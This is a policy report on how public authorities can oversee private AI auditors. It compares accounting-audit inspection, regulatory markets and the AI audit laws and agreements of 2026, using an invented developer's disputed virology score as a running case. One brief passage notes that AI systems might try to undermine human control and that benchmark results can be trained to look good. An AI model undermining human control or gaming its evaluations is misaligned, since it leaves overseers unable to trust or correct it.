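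These failures weaken the case for replacing private auditors with civil servants, but they do not remove the conflict of interest. The Center for Democracy and Technology, an American advocacy group, warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed system of outside assessment could "do more to protect AI companies than people". Its example is a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears too narrow to have changed employers' behaviour much. In the Gujarat experiment, private firms still did the audits. The plants lost only the power to choose their auditors and set their pay, and someone else repeated a fifth of the readings.

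## How can a public authority oversee private auditors?

The Gujarat experiment changed who chose the auditors, who paid them and who rechecked their readings. A public authority can also decide who may work as an auditor, what an audit must cover, what the auditor may see, who receives the report and what happens after a failure. The table lists these controls in the order they would apply to an audit of Larkfield.

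| Question | Options | Failure it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may practise? | Licence, accreditation, public register | Auditors who lack skill or have a stake in the result | Fewer firms, and higher barriers for new ones |
| Who picks the auditor? | Developer, compulsory rotation, assignment by the authority | Developers look for a lenient firm | A new auditor has to learn the systems |
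| Who pays? | Developer, or a pooled fund fed by a levy on all developers | The auditor softens findings to keep the fee | Someone has to set the right price |
| What must the auditor examine? | The developer's own criteria, or public standards | The audit avoids the main risks | Standards go out of date |
| What may she see? | Whatever the contract allows, or whatever the law entitles her to | The developer withholds the worst evidence | More people can leak secrets |
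| Who receives the report? | Management, the board, the authority, the public | Bad findings disappear | Staff may speak less openly |
| Who rechecks the work? | Nobody, another firm, public inspectors | Careless or invented results | Inspectors need the same rare skills as auditors |
| What follows failure? | Compulsory fixes, fines, loss of licence, lawsuits | Companies and auditors ignore the findings | Timid opinions and fewer auditors |

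### Who may practise

Shea Brown, who runs the assurance firm BABL AI, told Fathom that clients can't tell from outside whether an audit firm is equipped to do the work, and that he would build accreditation first. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme with several tiers and specialist endorsements, so a firm could qualify to check release approvals without qualifying to test whether a model helps with weapons. The think tank interface wants the European Union's AI Office to oversee such a scheme for evaluators.

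A licence can also set rules on independence, and evaluators have started to write their own. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, calls for evaluators that no developer owns or governs, that do no other significant business with developers, and that accept no payment that depends on their findings.

The details of such rules matter. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) criticises AEF-1, the forum's longer independence standard. The standard's check on employment misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. In the paper's invented example, a developer offers its evaluator a job at four times his salary during the evaluation. The standard also requires an evaluator to disclose that a competitor owns a share of it, but does not expressly forbid a competitor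 to control it.

An authority could close most of these gaps by requiring a cooling-off period, a fixed time that must pass before someone moves between a developer and its auditor in either direction. American law makes senior members of an accounting team wait a year before they take a top financial job at a company they audited, and it bars accounting firms from selling many kinds of consultancy to their audit clients. Desai raises the same conflict of interest for AI, where the firm that reviews a developer's controls may have helped design them.

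Strict rules are expensive to meet in a field with so few experts. They can also protect firms already in the market. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) warns about capture, in which industry gains control of its overseers, and about "regulatory moats", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). If only a large accounting firm can afford the licence, the small specialists who know most about advanced models will have to work as its subcontractors or leave the market. Provisional licences for narrow tasks would reduce this danger.

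### Choosing and paying the auditor

Rotation is the mildest limit on a company's choice of auditor. In the United States, the partner who leads the audit of a listed company must step down from that role after five years, but the firm can stay. The European Union generally makes listed companies change firms after ten years, or later if they meet certain conditions. Rotation limits how much future income an auditor can protect by being lenient, but it does not stop the company from picking a lenient successor.

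The authority could assign Larkfield an auditor, either by drawing a name at random, as the researchers did in Gujarat, or by matching the auditor's skills to the job. It could also let Larkfield choose from three names, to allow for practical concerns such as a conflict with a rival's audit. Thurnherr and colleagues suggest a lighter measure, having someone introduce outside evaluators to AI companies. This would help good evaluators find work, but companies could still turn them down.

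If developers keep the choice, the authority at least needs a register of every audit they commission. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that an honest auditor finds 70 per cent of the time. One audit then misses it with a probability of 30 per cent. If Larkfield quietly hires three auditors and publishes only the best report, the chance that at least one of them misses the flaw is

1 − 0.7³ ≈ 66 per cent,

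provided their mistakes are independent. None of the three has to be dishonest. With a register that auditors enter before they start work, readers can see that two reports are missing.

Even when the authority assigns an auditor, the auditor may still depend on the developer to pay promptly or to buy other services, so payment needs a separate rule. The authority can collect a levy from all developers and use it to pay auditors. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a single body to accredit and fund evaluators.

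A ban on payment by result, like the one in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter, achieves less than a pooled fund, because Larkfield can still pay a flat fee whatever the auditor finds and hire a different auditor next year. But a pooled fund requires an official to set the fee. If the fee is too low, auditors skip work, as many probably did in Gujarat. Auditors who depend on the authority for assignments may also try to please it, which is a real danger if the government is in a dispute with the developer. Assigning auditors by random draw protects against this better than letting an official choose them.

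### What the auditor examines and may see

Rumman Chowdhury told Fathom that she helps to define what "good" means in each of her projects. A public standard could instead list the questions auditors have to answer and let them choose the methods. The authority would also set the scope of the audit, which developers might otherwise narrow. CDT has noted that the industry's proposals mostly concern catastrophic risks and may miss harm to civil rights.

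Cotra doubts that the science is developed enough to base a standard on. Researchers have no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and a good score on an alignment benchmark may only mean that training taught the model to do well on it. A pass mark for such risks would look more exact than it is. An authority can still require auditors to publish their evidence and explain their reasoning, and it can add pass marks later for the risks that researchers learn to measure.

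An auditor's access usually depends on a contract. Bak-Coleman points out that a developer can influence an evaluation because it controls the evaluator's future access, and no independence rule that binds only the evaluator can prevent that. Giving auditors a legal right to enter premises, read records and question staff removes the developer's leverage. It also exposes secrets to more people, so it should come with limits on what auditors may copy and penalties for leaks.

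### Where the report goes

An auditor who reports only to Larkfield's management depends on management to act on the findings. Brundage and colleagues want the board and executives, and in some cases regulators, to receive the full report, and the public to get a summary or redacted version. *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, a critique of New York's AI safety law, argues that confidentiality agreements should never keep findings from regulators, because findings withheld from them could not lead to enforcement.

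Readers of the public version need enough detail to judge it. *Assessing AI* (Bogen, 2025) recommends that assessors disclose their methods, their assumptions and the version of the system they tested.

If auditors pass everything to the authority immediately, engineers will speak less freely to them, and the authority will receive early drafts that contain mistakes. One workable rule is for the auditor to report a serious danger within days but otherwise send only the final report, with a list of the findings she changed after the developer saw the draft. The authority could then ask why she downgraded a finding from serious to minor.

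### How the accounting board inspects auditors

The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) has used many of these controls for more than twenty years. Congress created it as a non-profit body in 2002 after the collapse of Enron. A firm must register with the board before auditing a listed company. The board writes auditing standards, inspects firms and imposes penalties that include fines, bans on individual accountants and loss of registration. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, which would need government approval for its standards and could revoke accreditation.

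A committee of the audited company's directors hires the accounting firm, and the company pays it. The American model therefore leaves the basic conflict of interest in place and relies on the board's inspections to control it. A compulsory fee funds the inspectors. For 2026 it totals $306.0 million, of which listed companies pay $280.3 million and brokers and dealers the rest, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC Approves PCAOB's 2026 Budget with Major Cuts to Spending*.

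Every year, inspectors examine each firm that audits more than 100 public companies. They examine smaller firms at least every three years. They choose some of a firm's audits, mostly ones they consider risky, and concentrate on the parts where mistakes are likely. They read the auditors' working papers and question the team, but don't repeat the whole audit. If they suspect a fault, they send the firm a written comment, and the firm can reply.

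Part I.A of the public report contains the most serious findings, which concern audits in which the firm gave its opinion without enough evidence. A careless auditor may approve accounts that happen to be correct, so a finding does not mean that the company's accounts were wrong. The PCAOB (2026) says this in its report on Deloitte, where inspectors found such faults in three of 64 audits.

The PCAOB keeps its criticism of a firm's general quality control confidential for 12 months. It publishes the criticism only if the firm fails to fix the problem to the board's satisfaction in that time, as happened with one firm in March 2026. This gives the firm a reason to make changes quickly, but its clients may rely on it for a year without knowing about its weaknesses.

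Inspection works only if an audit firm can't predict which files the inspectors will open. Between 2015 and 2017, KPMG obtained confidential lists of planned inspections with the help of former employees it had hired from the US audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. KPMG paid $50 million in 2019 to settle charges over this and over cheating in staff training exams. An AI authority would recruit from the same small group of experts as the firms it inspects, so it would also need cooling-off periods before its own staff could join those firms.

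### What the inspection results show

Inspectors found serious faults in 12 per cent of the audits they selected at the Big Four firms in 2020, 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*. The rate fell to 20 per cent in 2024 and 8 per cent in 2025.

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) asks whether the latest drop in the rate is believable, because progress would normally slow as the rate nears zero. The firms may have improved, but the inspectors may also have become less strict or picked easier files. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the better results coincided with a mostly new board and inspection programme. The published rates alone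 can't show which explanation is right, or how much of the earlier rise came from tougher inspectors.

An authority could test whether a fall in reported faults is due to the inspectors or the auditors by having a new team of inspectors regrade some old files without seeing the earlier grades. If the new team finds fewer faults in the same files, the difference comes from the inspectors.

Differences between large firms are also hard to interpret. Flook's *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* reports that the rate of faulty files for 2025 was 5 per cent at Deloitte and EY, 9 per cent at PwC and 13 per cent at KPMG. Even if inspectors had chosen Deloitte's 64 files at random, finding three faulty ones would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 13 per cent.

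The gap between large and smaller firms is much clearer. BDO and Grant Thornton had rates of 34 and 33 per cent in 2025. Across all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB found serious faults in 46 per cent of selected audits in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. Audits of brokerage firms were the worst, with faults in 66 per cent of those selected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). Financial auditing is an old profession with detailed standards and licensed staff. AI auditing has neither yet, and many of its firms are small, so an authority should expect to find a lot of bad work in the early years.

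Two decades of inspection have not made faulty audits rare outside the largest firms. But without inspectors, investors could not know that at some firms a third or more of the audits inspected lacked enough evidence, because an audit opinion looks the same whether or not enough evidence supports it.

A levy protects an overseer such as the board from the annual contest over government spending, but the overseer remains exposed to Congress and to the officials who set the levy. An attempt in Congress to abolish the board and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) failed in 2025. The SEC approves the board's budget and rules. It cut the board's 2026 budget by 9.4 per cent to $362 million and the chair's pay by 52 per cent, as CFO Dive reports. It also removed four of the five board members, according to Parker Poe's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor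 Watchdog, PCAOB*. The SEC's chairman called the board's mission crucial and presented the pay cuts as a return to the ethos of public service.

The new chair of the US audit board, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to use audit firms' internal assessments to find the riskiest audits, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He thinks the board could then inspect more of them. The change could direct inspectors to real problems, but it would give firms some influence over which audits they inspect. An AI authority could avoid choosing between audits for now, because there are so few developers and major audits that inspectors could review every one.

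### Penalties for auditors and developers

Inspection and punishment can partly replace each other. In the earlier invented example, an audit firm with four clients did better by being lenient unless the chance of discovery was above one in three. If the authority rechecks half of all audits and recognises 80 per cent of the lenient ones it rechecks, the chance of discovery is 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 per cent, so the firm does better by being strict.

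If the firm would lose its licence on discovery, it would also lose all the income from its other three clients, or $7.5 million over five years. Leniency, which saves the firm $1.25 million in expected income, would then be profitable only if the chance of discovery were below 1.25 / 7.5, or about 17 per cent. Rechecking a quarter of the audits would be enough, since the chance of discovery would be 0.25 × 0.8, or 20 per cent.

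The threat to close an audit firm has to be believable, and an authority may not dare to close one if only three are qualified. The authority needs smaller penalties that it would actually use, such as fines, a ban on taking new clients, or suspending the person who led the audit. These would let the firm keep working for its other clients.

Liability gives injured people a remedy that doesn't depend on the authority. According to Fathom, it is almost entirely unresolved who pays when an AI system passes an audit and later causes harm. Open-ended liability discourages firms from entering the market, and insurers have little basis for pricing the risk. A legislature could make auditors liable for careless or dishonest work but not for reasonable judgements that turn out to be wrong, and require them to carry insurance. Courts would then need a standard for deciding whether an audit was careless,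 so this remedy also depends on the standards.

None of these penalties makes the developer repair its model. According to CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026), effective outside assessment depends on eight factors. Miranda Bogen, a co-author, told a reporter that testing must be accompanied by measures such as measurement standards, ways to tell the relevant outsiders about failed safety checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear allocation of responsibilities. Without such tools, she said, testers can't change how companies behave. Rubio-Licht (2026) adds in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that a developer whose model fails should have to make it safe or not release it.

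Bogen's point is that the auditor has to report the problem correctly, and somebody else needs the power to order a repair. If the auditor had both jobs, Larkfield would have a much stronger reason to pressure her. A public authority can also defend a repair order in court more easily than she can.

### Regulatory markets

All these controls are designed for a system in which a public authority writes the rules and private firms check compliance. The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed giving private firms a larger role through what they call regulatory markets. The government would set the outcomes it wants and license private regulators to achieve them. Every developer would have to buy the services of one of these regulators, which would write detailed rules for its clients and monitor their compliance.

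If the government required that AI models give beginners no serious help with biological weapons, one private regulator might insist on long tests before release, while another might allow earlier releases but watch continuously for dangerous use. Larkfield could choose either regulator, and switch if a competing regulator found a cheaper way to reach the same outcome. Hadfield and Clark argue that legislators and public regulators lack the specialised knowledge to write good technical rules and keep them current, whereas private regulators would have a commercial reason to invest in better methods.

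The regulation of lawyers in England and Wales has some of these features. A public body, the Legal Services Board, oversees several regulators, and some law firms can choose which one regulates them.

One risk of private regulation is that developers will choose the most lenient regulator. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem because their clients could take their business elsewhere, and private regulators would have more discretion than those agencies because they would also write the rules. Hadfield and Clark argue that the government must oversee the regulators and withdraw the licence of any that fails to achieve the required outcomes. If that works, a lax regulator loses its licence and therefore its business, so regulators can compete on cost and method but not on leniency.

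This answer is convincing where outcomes are frequent enough to count. An authority can compare how often each regulator's clients leak user data or how quickly they close a known security hole. It fails for rare disasters. If a lax regulator's clients have a 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of ten years without one is

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 per cent.

A careful regulator that cuts the yearly risk to 0.01 per cent has a 99.9 per cent chance of the same clean record. The government probably could not tell the two regulators apart until it was too late.

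Officials could use substitutes for the missing outcomes, such as near misses or the time a government team needs to get past a developer's safeguards. But private regulators would then optimize for these measures, and choosing good measures would require expertise in government that the proposal was meant to make unnecessary. Developers would find it harder to escape a strict regulator if they could switch regulators only once in several years, and only after the authority had seen the old regulator's unresolved findings.

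The small number of developers also makes private regulators heavily dependent on each client. If three regulators share six clients equally, each loses half its income when one of its clients leaves. An authority could support a market of private regulators for the many companies that build products on AI models, but for the most advanced developers it would do better to assign auditors and write the main rules itself.

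### Which controls suit which audit

An authority has limited staff, so it should use each control where that control can detect or prevent the most likely failure.

| Type of audit | Most useful controls | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box tests | Published methods, advance registration and repeat tests by a second team | Another team can put questions to the same version and compare scores |
| Compliance audits | Inspection of the auditor's files, with a new sample of the developer's records | The approvals, logs and dates still exist afterwards |
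| Adequacy assessments | Assignment by the authority, payment from a pooled fund and published reasoning | A second reviewer can't easily prove that a judgement was lenient |
| Security audits | Accredited testers, background checks or clearances, and restricted reports | An incompetent or disloyal tester could help a thief |

For black-box tests, the auditor can publish her procedure, her tools and the hours she spent, but keep the test questions secret until she has replaced them. The authority should keep its own separate set of questions for its repeat tests.

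File inspection works for compliance audits, as it does for accounting, because an inspector can retrace the auditor's steps. This requires auditors to keep their working papers for several years, including notes on evidence they decided to ignore. Larkfield also has to keep its logs, or the inspector can check only what the auditor copied.

Security audits need more control before the work starts, because inspecting an audit afterwards can't undo a leak from the auditor. The authority should check the auditor's own security beforehand, as the US government does with the firms that assess defence contractors. After the audit, the authority could publish which class of attacker the audit considered and whether the company passed, but keep the details confidential.

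### A disputed score at Larkfield

An auditor puts the 300 virology questions to a new Larkfield model, which answers 159 correctly, or 53 per cent. The company's limit is 50 per cent. Larkfield objects that 20 of the questions the model got right are too ambiguous to count. Without them, the score is 139 out of 280, or 49.6 per cent, and the company may release the model.

| | Light oversight | Strict oversight |
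|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | Larkfield hires any registered firm | The authority assigns a licensed firm |
| Payment | Larkfield pays after the final report | A pooled fund pays a fixed fee |
| Criterion | Larkfield's own wording | A public standard: the whole 95 per cent interval must lie below the limit |
| Report | Management receives it and may publish a summary | Larkfield and the authority receive it on the same day |
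| Dispute | The auditor and Larkfield negotiate | Outside virologists decide within ten working days |
| Release in the meantime | Allowed | Not allowed |

Under light oversight, the auditor may refuse to change the score. Desai writes that an evaluator in a dispute like this must be able to stand behind the evidence. But Larkfield can release the model anyway, publish nothing and hire someone else next year. Or the auditor may agree to the change in good faith, because some of the 20 questions are badly written. The model goes on sale that week with a reported score of 49.6 per cent, and nobody outside the two companies learns of the 53 per cent score.

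That concession would be a mistake, even if Larkfield is right about all 20 questions. The company looked for ambiguity only among the questions the model answered correctly. Under strict oversight, the virologists review all 300 without knowing which ones those are. If ambiguous questions are equally common among the 141 the model got wrong, the virologists remove about 18 more. The score becomes 139 out of 262, or 53 per cent again.

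The model would not have met the public standard on Larkfield's own count either. With 280 questions, the interval around 49.6 per cent runs from about 44 to 55, which is partly above the limit. An authority that sets this rule in advance will have fewer disputes to decide, because a shift of two or three points in a score seldom changes the result.

The strict design also holds back some models that are below the limit. On a test of 300 questions, a model has to score about 44 per cent or less to pass. Larkfield could close most of the gap between that score and the limit by using 3,000 questions, which would raise the highest passing score to 48 per cent, but somebody would have to write and check ten times as many questions.

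## What do the laws and agreements of 2026 ask of auditors?

Every law and agreement in force at the end of 2026 is far less strict than the oversight imagined for Larkfield's virology test. Illinois has enacted a law requiring yearly audits of large developers. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national audit and have licensed private bodies judge whether the largest developers' safeguards are good enough. Six companies have promised the White House that they will hire outside auditors, and the European Union expects outside tests of the most capable models. In all four cases the developer hires its own auditor.

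The table compares the four. The Illinois column follows the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, and the FRONTIER column follows the *Section-by-Section Summary* of the bill by Rep. Lori Trahan, who co-sponsors it. The White House accord column follows Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). The European column covers the code of practice for general-purpose AI models, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. An IVO, or independent verification organization, is a private body that the government licenses to assess developers.

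| | Illinois law | FRONTIER Act | White House accord | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | Enacted; audits start in January 2028 | Bill in the House | Voluntary | Voluntary, but a binding law stands behind it |
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10²⁶ operations, if yearly revenue exceeds $500 million | Same training threshold, with two tiers by revenue and AI spending | Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia | Signatories with models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
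| Type of audit | Compliance | Compliance for both tiers, plus adequacy for the higher one | Whether internal controls work | Tests of the model |
| Access | All materials reasonably necessary | For the IVO, unredacted materials and records at any time | Undefined | Enough to test the model, including versions with few safeguards |
| Who may audit | Anyone with demonstrated competence | A licensed IVO for adequacy | An independent "auditor or evaluator" | Evaluators with relevant expertise and good security |
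| Who chooses and pays | Developer, but it may not pay by result | Developer hires | Developer hires | Developer appoints |
| Who sees the result | Developer; the state and the public get a redacted report | Officials and the public get a redacted compliance report | A committee of the company's board | The EU's AI Office, as far as confidentiality allows |
| Enforcement | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation | Up to $1 million per violation per day | None | Fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher |

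### The Illinois audit

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois law on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that California and New York already had similar rules on transparency and incident reports, but only Illinois requires an audit. Most of the law takes effect in January 2027, but the duties to publish a safety framework and hire an auditor start on 1 January 2028.

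The framework must cover ten topics, including how the developer recognises dangerous capabilities, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages the risks of models its own staff use. An auditor would therefore have to look at the stronger model that Larkfield's engineers used for months before any release. But Illinois sets no minimum for any of the ten topics, so Larkfield could satisfy the law with a very lax limit on the virology test.

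The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", explains any material deviations and recommends improvements. She also assesses the company's internal controls, including whether it has given senior staff the power to carry out the framework. This goes somewhat beyond checking signatures, since a chief risk officer can sign forms without having any real authority.

The auditor doesn't have to test a model or try to steal its weights. The law requires a developer to disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it sets no minimum for their involvement. On security, the auditor checks whether Larkfield follows its published practices, which may be far too weak to stop an attack by a state.

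The auditor's right of access covers all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of whatever the developer publishes. But the developer may restrict note-taking and copying, and may require her to read documents on its premises. These limits protect secrets, but they could leave few working papers for anyone who later inspects the audit. The right does not expressly extend to interviews, so a developer could dispute whether she may question an engineer.

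Any firm can do the audit if it has demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting experts in the safety of advanced models. An accounting firm that subcontracts a specialist would probably qualify, and no state body checks an auditor's competence in advance. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Such standards exist in accounting but mostly not in AI auditing. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk is a voluntary one from NIST, the US standards agency.

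Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, but the law doesn't define "financial interest." Shares clearly count, but a large consulting contract might not, and consultancies already sell both audits and consulting. The law also lets Larkfield change auditors after an unwelcome report.

The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it. The attorney general and the state's emergency management agency also receive the redacted copy. If they ask for access to the report, the developer may still black out trade secrets and details that affect security, but it must describe and justify what it removes. The attorney general might obtain the full text in a lawsuit, but the grounds for suing may be in the text the developer blacked out.

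A developer that skips the audit or breaks its own framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. A $1 million penalty is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year, and 0.005 per cent for one that takes in $20 billion.

Because the law penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, an auditor who reports a material deviation gives the attorney general evidence against her own client. Larkfield therefore has a further reason to look for a lenient auditor. The law has no penalty for careless auditing.

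OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill, according to the Daily Herald. Both already publish safety frameworks and work with outside evaluators, so complying should cost them less than it would a newcomer. The Trump administration strongly opposes state laws that regulate AI developers, but Levi and colleagues note that Illinois went ahead anyway.

### California, Virginia and New York

Campaigners had also sought an audit requirement in California and New York, but it was dropped from both states' earlier laws, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to check those disclosures.

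In 2026 California began to regulate AI auditors. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group whose staff testified on the bills, lists two linked measures among the year's new laws. SB 813 has a state agency convene working groups to set standards and procedures for independent verification organizations (IVOs). AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and bars anyone not on it from offering or conducting an AI audit. As the group describes them, neither measure requires developers to buy an audit.

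The registry will show who is in the market, but the value of being on it depends on standards that the working groups have yet to write. The registry's effect also depends on how California defines an audit. If the definition is broad, a researcher who probes a chatbot for flaws might have to register first, which would discourage the evaluators who depend least on developers. If it is narrow, firms could avoid the registry by calling their work an assessment.

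Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study how the state could license IVOs and to recommend a bill, which legislators could consider in early 2027. The Transparency Coalition thinks the state could suit new audit firms because many technology companies near Washington already work for the government.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

*Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026. The House referred it to two committees that day, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026).

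Its prospects in this Congress are poor. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors must reintroduce any bill it has not passed by then.

The bill uses the same training threshold as Illinois but sorts developers by revenue and AI spending over the previous three years. A large developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on AI. A very large one has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion. All the invented companies below have trained a model above the threshold.

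| Company | Revenue last year | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up with little to sell yet | $40 million | $60 million | $2 billion | No audit | Compliance audit |
| Established software company | $2 billion | $6 billion | $800 million | Compliance audit | No audit |
| Larkfield | $3 billion | $6 billion | $9 billion | Compliance audit | Compliance audit |
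| Larkfield a year later | $5 billion | $10 billion | $14 billion | Compliance audit | Compliance audit and IVO |

The spending test covers a well-funded start-up that Illinois's law would not cover, which makes sense because a model can be dangerous before it earns any money. The training threshold may cause trouble later if developers learn to train equally capable models with fewer operations, because some of those models would then fall outside the law. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could raise the thresholds by rule, but the summary by Rep. Lori Trahan mentions no power to lower them, so only Congress could bring those models back under the law.

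The bill would require every large developer to have an annual compliance audit. It improves on Illinois's law because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to set minimum requirements for safety frameworks, so a company could no longer pass by promising very little. The penalties are also heavier. Larkfield could owe up to $30 million for going 30 days without a required audit, compared with at most $1 million for a first violation in Illinois.

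### What an IVO would judge

A very large developer would also have to retain an IVO to assess, on a continuing basis, whether its framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards are adequate. The bill's test is whether the safeguards ensure that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk.

That test is hard to apply. Suppose an IVO estimates that Larkfield's model brings $50 billion a year in benefits, and that the worst plausible disaster would cost $5 trillion. The benefits outweigh the risk if the yearly chance of the disaster is below

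50 billion / 5,000 billion = 1 per cent.

One IVO might put the chance at 0.5 per cent and approve the safeguards, while another might put it at 2 per cent and reject them, and neither could prove the other wrong. The bill also counts $1 billion in property damage from a single incident as a catastrophe. If regulators treated the definition as simple arithmetic, a model with $50 billion in benefits could pass despite causing dozens of such incidents a year. The licensing rules or the framework requirements would have to exclude that reading.

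The bill is clearer about who is responsible for mistakes when several firms share the work. An IVO may subcontract specialised parts but remains fully responsible for the whole. The IVO may not materially misrepresent anything in a report or opinion.

Fathom, the organisation that interviewed evaluators for its study of the field, supports the bill. It likes that the government would set one public standard, license competing verifiers and revoke the licence of any whose work proves unreliable. Fathom has a stake in the idea, since one of its members writes in the Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article about the earlier draft, that they developed the IVO model with colleagues. Competition could also push verifiers to be lenient, a danger familiar from credit ratings, because a very large developer would choose which of them to hire.

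The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would have to report every year on the IVO market and on how independent IVOs are from the AI industry. If it found, for example, that one IVO earned most of its income from a single developer, Congress would have to decide what to do, unless the Under Secretary had already set a limit in the licensing rules.

### The 72-hour referral

An IVO that determines that a model poses a present or impending catastrophic risk would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Larkfield's IVO would have to do so if it concluded that the company was about to lose control of its internal model. The Secretary could suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

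A provisional order would lapse after 45 days. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and it could continue after that only if the Secretary made a new finding. Larkfield could ask for a rapid hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to federal court. Anyone who violated an order could owe up to $10 million a day, and a deliberate violation would be a crime.

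Under this arrangement, the auditor reports the danger and somebody else has the power to act on it, as Miranda Bogen recommends. Its weak point is that the 72 hours start only when the IVO makes its own determination, so an IVO that fears losing a client worth tens of millions of dollars can delay its conclusion by continuing to investigate. A duty to report serious evidence even before the IVO reaches a conclusion would be harder to evade.

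The procedure would also limit the government, since it would be the only way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Commerce Department faced no such burden of proof when it used export controls against two Anthropic models in June 2026. But officials could still act on other legal grounds, so the bill would not rule out a similar action.

### Should a federal audit replace the state ones?

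The FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing new substantive obligations on developers concerning catastrophic risk, whether for transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois law as one target of this ban. If Congress passed the bill in time, the Illinois audit might never take place. States could still regulate how people use AI, protect minors and set rules for what their own agencies buy. California's registry might also survive, because it binds auditors, not developers.

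*Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026) reports that the bill's sponsors want uniform national standards instead of a patchwork of state rules. Under the state laws, developers have 15 days to report a serious incident in California but 72 hours in Illinois and New York. New York also defines a catastrophe by 100 deaths or serious injuries, while the other two states use 50. A federal authority could also brief auditors on classified threats, which a state cannot easily do.

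The three state laws are very similar, which weakens the patchwork argument. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls them "substantially harmonized" and argues that they already form a national standard in practice, since developers offer the same models everywhere. A company that meets the strictest of the three on each point has little left to do for the others. Illinois has also prepared for a federal law by letting developers comply through federal rules that include equivalent or stricter audits and incident reports.

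Opponents worry more about losing the state laws than about duplication. The June draft would have frozen state laws on AI development for three years. Trade unions, consumer advocates and House Democrats objected to it, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill restricts states in a narrower area, but its summary gives no end date.

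The strongest reason to keep the state laws is that the federal government may do little to carry out a law of its own. The Commerce Department's AI testing centre has had little money and no stable leadership in 2026, and a new licensing office in the same department could have the same problems. If the office licensed no competent IVOs, or supervised them badly, states could not respond by requiring their own audits. The bill would partly make up for this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive reports and enforce the federal duties. A better compromise would suspend the state audits only once the federal ones have begun.

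### The White House accord

President Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the term the president now uses for AI in general. The accord is two pages long and sets out four layers of control for companies that train and deploy advanced models:

- Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons.
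- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses whether the controls work.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the reports.

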